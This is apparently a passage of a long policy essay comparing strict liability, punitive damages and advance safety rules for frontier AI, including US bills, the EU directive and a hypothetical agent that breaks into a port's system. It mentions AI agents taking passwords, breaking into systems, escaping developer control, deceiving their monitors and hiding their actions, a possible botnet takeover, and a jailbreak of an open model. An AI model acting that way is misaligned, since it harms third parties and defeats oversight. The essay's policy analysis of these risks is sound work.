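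In the summary of a companion bill on strict liability, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when the decisions about design, training and safety happen inside a few labs. It calls this an "impossible burden", which seems too strong. A plaintiff whose case survives a motion to dismiss can demand internal documents, and Abraham and Sharkey argue that courts seldom need to know why a model did what it did. But documents would not solve a problem Weil identifies, which is that a negligence plaintiff usually has to name a precaution the company should have taken, and with advanced AI perhaps nobody knows which precaution would have worked. Courts rarely consider whether building the system at all was careless.

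Arnold and the institute both say that large developers use their contracts to pass liability on to smaller businesses, which can do little to test or repair the model. A freight company that wants the best AI agent on the market has to accept more or less whatever terms the developer offers.

Arnold recommended that Congress:

- make developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons
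- create strict liability for harm from what models do on their own, such as copying themselves out of the developer's control, altering themselves or pursuing goals they set themselves
- let a victim collect the full loss from any one of the responsible companies, which would then divide the bill among themselves (lawyers call this joint and several liability)
- limit developers' use of contracts that make other businesses cover their losses
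- declare that AI systems are products
- preserve lawsuits under state law, and make clear that Section 230 does not protect generative AI

Under this plan, the port's victims could sue the developer on two grounds, because a port is critical infrastructure and the agent acted on its own. Arnold called "the model did it" an "untenable defense". According to the statement, Congress could treat the recommendation as precautionary because AI systems had not yet displayed such independent behavior, but OpenAI's agents have since done so.

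Arnold did not think liability was enough on its own. In the statement, Arnold also called for legal duties to test models for dangerous abilities, monitor them after release and report harm, and for an agency to keep those duties up to date. Arnold wanted the law to encourage quick detection of damage that a company could contain and repair. For damage beyond a company's ability to contain or repair, such as a model disrupting the financial system, Arnold wanted most of the obligations to apply before the harm occurred.

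### Weil's proposals

In his 2024 paper "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence", Weil proposes treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, so that developers would be strictly liable for the harm it causes. Courts could do this without Congress. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that many judges follow, applies the label to activities that are not in common use and that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved is careful. More than a billion people use AI, but only a few companies build the most advanced models, so the result may depend on whether a judge takes the activity to be using AI or building those models. Judges have seldom added new activities to the category. Most of the port's losses are also financial, so they fit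 poorly under a rule about physical harm. A statute could settle these questions before the next accident.

Strict liability could reduce harm more than a negligence rule does. A developer that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for precautions that no court knows about, such as better training methods, and to run fewer risky tests. "Strict Liability versus Negligence", a 1980 article by Shavell, showed that under a negligence rule, a company that is already careful enough to avoid liability gains nothing by doing less of a dangerous activity. In the earlier example of the form-filling agent, the developer chose the same precautions under either rule, but that example assumed that a court could evaluate every precaution.

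Strict liability still fails for a disaster so large that no company could pay for it, or that leaves no court to order payment. For these risks Weil proposes punitive damages, which are damages on top of compensation. The developer would pay them after a smaller accident, one it can afford, if that accident shows that the developer was also running the larger risk. Suppose a developer's agents carry these two risks:

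| Event | Chance per year | Harm | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident the developer can pay for | 1% | $100 million | $1 million |
| Catastrophe | 1 in 1 million | $10 trillion | $10 million |

The expected harm is $11 million a year. If courts award only compensation, the developer expects to pay $1 million of it, because it will never pay for the catastrophe. The punitive award has to make up the difference, and it can only do so in the 1% of years that have an accident:

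punitive damages = expected harm from catastrophe ÷ chance of accident = $10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion.

After an accident, the developer would therefore owe $100 million in compensation and $1 billion in punitive damages. A 1% chance of paying $1.1 billion costs it $11 million a year on average, which equals the harm it risks causing. Now suppose a better monitoring system costs $3 million a year and halves both risks. If the developer owed only compensation, the system would save it $500,000 a year, so it wouldn't buy the system. Adding punitive damages raises the savings to $5.5 million a year, which makes the system worth buying.

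The method can also encourage precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. Suppose a $3 million filter halves the chance of the small accident and does nothing about the catastrophe. It prevents only $500,000 of expected harm but saves the developer $5.5 million in expected awards, so the developer would buy it even though the world would be hardly any safer. Weil proposes making the award depend on how closely the two risks are connected. A large award makes no sense when an airline's assistant quotes the wrong fare, but it does when an agent deceives the staff monitoring it in order to finish a task, because a precaution against that deception would probably also reduce the risk of something much worse.

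A jury would also have to estimate the chance of the catastrophe. The punitive damages in this example would be $10 billion if the chance were 1 in 100,000, and $100 million if it were 1 in 10 million. Experts' estimates differ by more than that factor of 100. The need for this estimate is the weakest part of the proposal, although ignoring the catastrophe amounts to treating its chance as zero.

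Present law is also an obstacle to Weil's proposal. Most states allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, whereas Weil would allow them against a developer that was neither. A legislature could change that rule, but it would have less power over the limit in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), where the Supreme Court said that the Constitution will seldom permit punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. The award in the example is exactly ten times the compensation. Weil also wants developers to carry liability insurance, partly because some could not pay for even an ordinary accident, and only a legislature could require the whole industry to carry it.

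### Four bills in Congress

As their sponsors and the press have described them, none of the four federal liability bills goes as far as Weil on punitive damages. The bills differ most over what a careful developer is liable for.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, covers only hacking. According to the most detailed press account, the Taiwanese report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable. An operator, the deployer or user who runs the agent, would be liable for recklessly letting it cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and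 state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

The hacking law already lets some victims sue for compensation, but not over the negligent design of software. The port therefore could not use it against a careless developer unless Congress also changed that exclusion. State hacking laws operate alongside the federal one, and the press accounts mention no plan to override them.

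How much fault the bill requires of a developer is less clear. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley wants AI companies to be liable for "reckless design", which would require proof that they consciously ignored a serious risk. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is easier to prove. The difference matters a lot when prison is a possible penalty. At the port, the developer had reasonable safeguards and would owe nothing under either standard.

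Hawley announced the bill on September 29. At a Senate hearing the next day, he said that if an AI product shuts down a bank or a hospital emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Other Republicans on his subcommittee mostly talked about competition with China. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that state tort law and the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices could already support civil cases against AI companies. He praised the common law, which judges develop case by case, for adapting to new situations. Even so, he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. On October 1, Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that Hawley and Murphy had introduced the bill.

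On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act for comment; she had not yet introduced it as a bill. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The port is such a third party because it never agreed to deal with the agent. Developers would be liable even if they took reasonable care, so the agent's developer would owe the port the full $50 million if the final text covers lost business as well as physical damage. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the remedy as damages. Since the draft is meant to help people sue, it presumably adds to state claims instead of replacing them.

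The oldest of the four is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. That would settle the question Arnold raised. Bexis (2025), who blogs for lawyers defending drug and device makers, lists four grounds on which a plaintiff could then sue a developer: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty (a specific promise about the product), and strict liability for a defective condition that makes the product unreasonably dangerous.

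The port's two negligence claims fail because the developer was careful. The warranty claim probably fails too, because the developer promised the port nothing. That leaves strict liability, which applies even if the developer exercised "all possible care", according to *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Leake & Andersson. The only exception the firm mentions is for harm caused by a substantial modification of the system. But the port must still prove a defect. Its lawyers would say that an agent that takes other people's passwords without permission is plainly defective. The developer would reply that every agent on the market sometimes does this and nobody knows how to build one that doesn't. That argument often succeeds in states that require plaintiffs to show a reasonable alternative design, and the developer would press for the same test here.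 So strict liability offers the port less under this bill than under Trahan's draft. Product law also fits poorly when a company is only testing a model, as OpenAI was in July, because it usually applies to things that companies sell or supply.

The port might not be able to bring the case. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, the US attorney general, a state attorney general, an individual or a class of individuals could sue in federal court. Courts usually read "individual" to mean a human being, but a shorter summary from the committee refers to "private actors", which could include companies. If courts adopt the narrow reading, the families could sue for their $1 million, but the port would have to persuade an attorney general to act.

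The bill would also strike out contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability, whether the claim arises under the bill or under state law. State claims would therefore remain available alongside the federal one. A court could hold a deployer such as the freight company liable in the developer's place, though the deployer could ask for dismissal if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). If the developer had gone bankrupt, the freight company might owe the $50 million for an agent that it did not build and could not fix. That protects victims, but it shifts losses to smaller businesses in the way that Arnold and the Future of Life Institute complain about.

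The fourth bill, the SAFE AI Act, appeared in the first week of December as a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Most of it is advance rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls its liability regime ambitious and describes it as holding developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. On that description, liability depends on whether anyone intended the action, not on how careful the developer was, so the developer of the agent that broke into the port's system would have to pay. That developer could escape liability if the freight company had told the agent to get in by any means necessary, because the break-in would then have been intended. The draft would not override stronger state laws, and most of its measures would take effect only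 after 18 months.

By early December, none of the four had become law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, so Hawley and Murphy would have to introduce theirs again. Durbin is leaving the Senate, so the AI LEAD Act will need another Democratic sponsor. Trahan's draft may have better prospects in the new Congress, which Hashim and colleagues expect the Democrats to control.

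### The European Union's product liability directive

In 2024, the European Union (EU) adopted a revised Product Liability Directive to replace a law from 1985. The new directive states that software is a product. Member countries have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market or into service after that date.

A product is defective under the directive if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts will consider how people can be expected to use it, whether it keeps learning after release, and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements. A developer remains responsible for defects that arise later from its updates or from its failure to supply security updates. Liability depends on the safety of the product, so the port's developer could not defend itself by showing how careful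 it had been.

Manufacturers are liable, including developers of AI systems. So are makers of defective components, which could include the developer of a model that another company built into its software. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in Europe. Any liable company may have to pay the full compensation, and none can avoid this through a contract with the victim.

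Victims must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can then try to disprove the defect or the link. These rules address the Future of Life Institute's complaint about evidence while still requiring a defect.

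Developers keep one defense that could be important for AI. They are not liable if the most advanced scientific knowledge available while they controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. Countries may remove this defense, but where it remains, developers will surely use it when a model does something no one had thought possible.

The directive covers a much narrower range of losses. Only people can claim, not companies. They can recover for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, invasions of privacy or discrimination. If the invented port were Rotterdam, the families could claim their $1 million under the directive, but the port and its customers would have to seek their $49 million under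 national laws that mostly require fault.

| Law or bill | Who can sue | When the developer is liable | What it owes in the port case | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | US and state attorneys general; some hacking victims | It lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that the agent could hack | Nothing | Introduced |
| CLAIM Act | Third parties harmed by AI | Even if it took reasonable care | $50 million | Discussion draft |
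| AI LEAD Act | US and state attorneys general, individuals, classes | It was negligent, broke a promise or supplied a dangerously defective system | Up to $50 million, if there was a defect | Introduced in 2025 |
| SAFE AI Act | Third parties, as described in the press | Its model took an unintended action against a third party | $50 million | Discussion draft |
| EU Product Liability Directive | People, not companies | Its product was defective | Up to $1 million | Applies from December 9 |

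Constantin dates Europe's decision in favor of liability to February 2025, but that month the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a different proposal, the AI Liability Directive. That directive would have made it easier to prove fault in cases that product law doesn't cover, and the port's $49 million would be such a case. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for trying again. The recent incidents also raise the question of who is responsible when an agent causes harm during testing, before any customer has it. Hugging Face probably could not have used the new product liability directive over the July break-in, because it is a company and OpenAI had not put the agents on the market.

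### Objections to strict liability

Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability might not work, could discourage open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

A company that must pay for accidents even when it was careful generally still has a reason to be careful, despite what some critics say, because careful companies have fewer accidents. A better objection is that if the developer always pays, the freight company has less reason to supervise its agent, and the port has less reason to change old passwords. Lawmakers can address this by reducing what a careless victim recovers, as most states already do in negligence cases, and by keeping deployers liable for their own conduct. The AI LEAD Act does the latter for deployers that misuse or modify a system.

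The objection about open-source AI is more serious. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download, alter and run the model, and the developer can no longer monitor or withdraw it. Under a liability rule without exceptions, the developer could owe damages for years because of what strangers do with the model, and many developers would stop publishing weights. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have asked policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they help defenders and make AI more transparent. But the developer's loss of control also makes these models dangerous. Mindgard, a British security company, got around the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and obtained information about terrorist plots, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

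Arnold anticipated this problem but had no complete solution. If Congress made developers liable for harm from stolen weights but not from published ones, a company could avoid liability by publishing its weights. Arnold suggested limiting strict liability to the largest developers, or letting others apply for a safe harbor. Neither would do much about Kimi K3, because an American court could order Moonshot AI to pay, but the money would be hard to collect in China. American companies that publish their models would then bear a cost that their Chinese competitors mostly avoid.

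Kahn's warning about customers' businesses follows from developers' incentives. A developer that has to pay for whatever the freight company's agent does may prefer to run the freight-booking service itself, where it controls how the agent works and keeps all the profit. The usual reply is that the developer can raise its price instead. If the chance of a $50 million accident is 1% a year, it could charge the freight company an extra $500,000 a year, and less if the company accepts tighter controls on the agent. But a developer that can't estimate the risk doesn't know how much to charge, and may refuse to sell for risky uses at all. Large developers with enough cash to absorb a loss would then have an advantage over small ones.

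Others think the expense is appropriate. *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), an essay that Factkeepers republished from The Conversation, argues that strict liability would move the risk of AI from society to the companies that hope to earn vast revenues from it. A use of AI that is profitable only if strangers bear the losses may not be worth having.

Bexis objects to the timing. The AI LEAD Act includes findings about harm from AI that seem to refer to lawsuits over chatbots, and when he wrote, no court had found a developer liable in those cases. He thinks Congress would be building a federal system on accusations. This is a fair criticism of the findings, but a weaker argument against legislating at all. If Congress waits for the courts, the rule for agents like the one at the port will be set in a lawsuit after an accident, and the victims will not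 know until the lawsuit ends whether anyone owes them anything.

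## The case for safety rules set in advance

A strict liability statute would compensate the port's victims, but only after the port had closed. Supporters of advance rules want the government to make developers test, monitor and restrict their systems before anything goes wrong. Most of them also want liability, but object to the administration offering it as a replacement for rules.

Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, argues that a company's duty to pay for damage is no reason not to regulate it. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, was responding to an interview with the investor Joe Lonsdale that Sacks had shared on X. He agrees with Lonsdale that AI companies should be liable, but points out that commercial aviation has both liability and regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner's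 design before it carries passengers, and families can still sue the manufacturer after a crash. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official whom Marcus quotes, made the same point about cars, drugs and financial services. In those industries, the government sets standards, checks that companies meet them and investigates incidents, and companies are liable for both violations and harm.

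Senator Hawley argued to Marcus for lawsuits over agency regulation at a hearing in May 2023. Hawley said federal agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and he asked Altman, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more and that it was unclear which laws covered some kinds of AI harm. Hawley asked whether he really thought the courts would be slower than Congress. It was a good question, because more than three years later Congress has still passed no law on the safety of the most advanced models. According to Marcus, Hawley now supports both liability and regulation.

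Abraham and Sharkey show that courts can decide many AI cases with existing law, so Marcus goes too far in calling liability "pointless" without the right regulation. His argument applies better where a lawsuit would come too late.

### What the rules would require

The best-known proposal, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, which has drastically sped up progress since the summer. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face, which did little economic damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

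His plan has three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like that of its employees. The evaluators would check how the company trains its models as well as the finished product, and would report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed to this step and called on governments to require it of other companies. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. This proposal led to the dispute over an antitrust waiver. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments.

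By November, Amodei was proposing legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. All five would apply before any harm occurred.

MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the summer's incidents happened during testing, before any outsider had access to the models. An approval process that began when a company wanted to release a model would have missed them. MacCarthy and Beier therefore want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI experiments.

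Others are less willing to let companies design the system. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined groups as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies in asking for mandatory government-set standards and mandatory independent audits. They also want states to remain free to go further than Congress.

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to Clayton and Kratsios about the government's ability to do this work. They called for a national response built on "standards, testing, auditing, and defensive AI", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* (October 13). They want the standards institute's AI center to have enough money and technical expertise to keep up with new models,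 and federal facilities, including the Energy Department's national laboratories, to be able to test models independently. A week earlier, Cantwell had proposed her own framework with mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that if Congress does not act, the states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens. Some states have started to act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

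### Shavell's four factors

Shavell's 1984 article, which also supplies part of the administration's reasoning, compares liability with safety regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm it causes, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Developers know more about their products than regulators do, which usually favors liability, but for frontier AI it does so less than Sacks's argument requires. The knowledge gap is smaller than in most industries because developers themselves often cannot predict what their models will do. Each developer also sees mainly its own incidents. Cantwell and Rounds wrote that companies and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and an agency with reports from every developer might notice a pattern that no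 single company could. The agency would need people who can interpret the reports, which is presumably why the senators asked for a budget. Embedded evaluators would narrow the gap further.

The case for advance rules is stronger when a developer could cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion runs a 1% chance each year of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $20 billion, so it expects to pay only $200 million a year. It would therefore refuse to spend $500 million a year on a precaution that removed the whole risk. Amodei's botnet would be an accident of this size, whereas any leading developer could pay for the harm caused by a false police tip.

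In a commentary for LawAI, the legal research group that published Arnold's statement, Weil disputes the claim that tort law cannot adequately address very large harms. He proposes punitive damages after smaller accidents, which would require a jury to estimate how likely a catastrophe was. A regulator deciding how strict to be has to make much the same estimate, but can make it before any accident and revise it as evidence comes in.

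Companies can also escape lawsuits. Shavell noted that harm may be spread across so many people that none loses enough to sue, may appear only years later, or may be impossible to trace. In the same LawAI commentary, Weil expects harm from AI to be fairly concentrated and traceable to particular systems and the companies behind them. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description. The false tip in Philadelphia fits it less well, because the police learned its source only when Anthropic told them. An agent that tried to hide its actions would be even harder to trace. The possibility that companies will escape lawsuits favors advance rules, especially rules about keeping logs and admitting outside inspectors.

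Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts spend nothing on companies that never hurt anyone, while a regulator has to check them all. This would be a serious objection to inspecting every business that uses AI, but it is a weaker one to inspecting only the few companies that train the most advanced models. Those inspections would cost little compared with what the companies spend on computing, and a lawsuit about an AI agent may need years of work by expensive experts. The costs of the two approaches therefore seem roughly even, as long as the rules cover only those few companies. If Sacks is right that Anthropic's threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, liability would again be cheaper.

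Judged by the four factors, liability is therefore better suited to common, moderate harm with an obvious victim, and advance rules are better suited to rare disasters and harm that outsiders would not notice.

### How rules and liability can work together

Shavell thought that using both public regulation and tort liability was generally better than choosing one. Sarel's *Restraining ChatGPT* includes a mixture of the two among the options for AI. An example with invented figures shows why a mixture can do better than either alone.

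Two developers, Alder and Birch, test AI agents. Alder's agents mostly use practice websites, and Birch's use the live internet. Each company can buy basic or full monitoring.

| Monitoring | Yearly cost | Expected harm, Alder | Expected harm, Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $4 million | $40 million |
| Basic | $1 million | $1 million | $20 million |
| Full | $4 million | $0.5 million | $2 million |

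The best outcome is for Alder to buy basic monitoring and Birch to buy full monitoring. Cost and harm then total $2 million for Alder and $6 million for Birch, or $8 million together. If both companies always paid for all the harm they caused, they would make these choices without a rule.

Now suppose victims recover only a quarter of their losses, because some never sue and the companies cannot pay for the worst accidents. Alder would expect to pay $1 million in damages with no monitoring. Basic monitoring would bring its total to $1.25 million, including the remaining damages, so it does no monitoring. Birch would expect to pay $10 million with no monitoring, $6 million with basic monitoring and $4.5 million with full monitoring, so it still buys full monitoring.

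| Policy | Alder buys | Birch buys | Total cost and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only | None | Full | $10 million |
| Rule requiring basic monitoring, no liability | Basic | Basic | $23 million |
| Rule requiring full monitoring, no liability | Full | Full | $10.5 million |
| Rule requiring basic monitoring, with liability | Basic | Full | $8 million |

Without liability, a regulator who could not tell the two companies apart would have to require full monitoring of both, which wastes money at Alder. With liability in place, the regulator can require less and leave it to Birch to do more. Shavell reached the same result in a mathematical model, also from 1984, in which the best standard is lower when companies face liability too. An administration that worries about burdensome rules could use this as an argument for combining rules with liability.

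A written standard also makes the court's job easier. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a car had hit a buggy that was traveling at night without the lights a New York statute required. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that driving without them, with no excuse, was negligence in itself, so the jury could not find it reasonable. The jury still had to decide whether the missing lights caused the collision. Many American courts follow this rule when a safety law was meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened. If a statute required developers to keep test agents off live websites, a victim would not need experts to testify about what a careful developer does.

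In September, Senate negotiators were considering a draft bill under which the commerce secretary could ask AI developers, before anyone sued, for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If that override extended to state negligence law, victims would lose much of their ability to sue, which is supposed to back up the rules.

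### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would use outside auditors to verify what developers do. Representatives Jay Obernolte of California and Scott Franklin of Florida, both Republicans, proposed it on July 23, with Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists requirements that depend on the developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, model cards (documents describing a model's abilities and test results), independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. The sponsors wanted uniform national standards in these areas to avoid rules that differ from state to state.

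Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues write that the new version would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. It would not override stronger state laws, and it sets no binding federal safety standards. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by December 4, and it faces the same January deadline as the liability bills.

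Independent audits could still provide evidence in court. Suppose an auditor tells a developer in March that its test agents can reach the live internet, the developer does nothing, and in July an agent damages a hospital's booking system. The hospital's lawyers would have a dated document showing that the company knew about the danger and could have acted. If the developer had instead fixed the problem in April, it would have good evidence of reasonable care.

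But an auditor needs a standard to measure the company against. Without binding standards, that may be the company's own risk-management framework or the government's voluntary practices, and a company that promises very little can easily keep its promises. The revised act would therefore help courts more in establishing what a developer did than in deciding what it should have done. That is why the groups that signed the September letter wanted the government to set the standards.

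### Objections to advance rules

Opponents say that regulators know too little to write good rules, and the history of aviation partly supports them. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety review of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Few people concluded that the government should stop certifying airliners. But the crashes show that approval provides little assurance when the regulator depends on the company to judge its own product, and a new AI regulator would be tempted to rely on AI companies in the same way.

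Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects to the basis of the rules and asks in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026) why the law should treat AI differently from people. The comparison is a good argument against banning any model that could do harm, but a weaker one against testing and containment, since the law already requires licenses from people who fly planes or store explosives.

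Rules also go out of date. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an essay in a Harvard law journal, argues that the law should not chase technology, however fast it moves. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei agrees that political institutions move much more slowly than AI, but he thinks the law should try to keep up. Congress can partly avoid the problem by requiring audits and risk assessments and leaving the technical details to an agency that can revise them. But developers would then know less about what the law will require of them next year, which is also a complaint about liability.

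People outside the administration also suspect that large companies will write the rules for themselves. The law professor Zephyr Teachout argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies want their own regulator and federal preemption of state laws to escape the laws that apply to everyone else. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei proposed a slowdown while his own company was winning the race.

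In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that researchers with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but weaker evidence that the rules would be fair, because a company can sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that suit its own methods. State laws offer some protection, since a company would have to win over many legislatures rather than one agency. *Call for State Regulation of AI* quotes Rubenstein's description of American federalism as "more resilient to regulatory capture and institutional failure".

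The objection most relevant to liability is that companies may use compliance as a defense. If a developer with basic monitoring owed nothing for accidents, Birch would stop at basic monitoring, and the total of cost and harm in the example would rise from $8 million to $23 million. That is worse than having liability and no rule. For this reason, Shavell argued that following a regulation should not release a company from liability. American courts generally agree. Unless the legislature has provided otherwise, they treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof of it. Congress could write that principle into an AI safety law, as it did for consumer products. Even then, a jury may hesitate to call a developer careless if a government-approved auditor had passed its work.

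## The case for limiting what developers owe

People who want to limit developers' liability argue that deployers and users should bear most of the loss because they make most of the choices that make a model dangerous. In the port case, the freight company gave the AI agent a task, access to a computer and permission to act without asking, and the agent could not have damaged the port's scheduling system without all three.

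The argument starts from the range of uses a single model can have. The same model can draft a wedding speech or book a freight slot, and its developer cannot list all the uses, let alone test them. A deployer usually has one use to consider, and decides which passwords the agent gets and who supervises it. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The deployer could be that party in many AI accidents.

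Suppose a developer has 1,000 business customers. Of these, 990 use the model to draft text that an employee reads before it is used. The other 10 let the model act on live booking systems, and each creates $100,000 of expected harm a year. A business can prevent that harm by having an employee approve each action, which costs $20,000 a year. If only the 10 businesses do this, they spend $200,000 to prevent $1 million of harm. If the developer cannot tell its customers apart and builds the approval step into the product for everyone, the customers spend $20 million to prevent the same $1 million of harm.

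Liability can also keep useful models off the market, because a developer that pays for all the harm its model does still collects only part of the benefit. A model might produce $10 million a year in benefits and $2 million in harm while earning its developer $1 million. The public is better off with the model, but a developer that owed the full damages would withdraw it. A company that sells access can raise its price to cover the risk, but one that gives away its model's weights cannot, so the argument is strongest for open-weight models.

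Congress has accepted similar reasoning before. In 1986, after lawsuits had driven several makers of childhood vaccines out of the market, Congress sharply limited suits against the remaining ones. It also created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates people injured by vaccines without making them prove that anyone was careless.

AI developers may need less protection than vaccine makers did. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Victims would then have to show that the developer was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. If Calo is right, a careful developer already owes nothing, although it may have to spend a lot on lawyers to prove it.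 An exemption would therefore mostly help developers that a jury would find negligent.

### Two bills that would protect developers

Bessent rejected any exemption, but legislators had already proposed two. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in June 2025. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client.

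The immunity depends on disclosure. Before deployment, the developer must publish a model card that covers training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. It must also publish the instructions that set the product's basic behavior, and may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, giving a written reason for each redaction. It must give professionals clear documentation of the ways the product is known to fail. A developer that discovers a serious new kind of failure has 30 days to update these documents, and it loses the immunity for any later harm that its delay causes. The immunity would override state law, but it would not cover recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud.

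Lummis's office argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that under the RISE Act, professionals would keep their legal duty to verify what an AI system produces and to stand behind their advice. Courts treat prescription drugs somewhat similarly. A drug maker generally has to warn the doctor rather than the patient, because the doctor decides who takes the drug. But a patient can still sue over a badly made drug, whereas the RISE Act would protect the developer of a poorly designed product as long as the developer disclosed the product's limitations.

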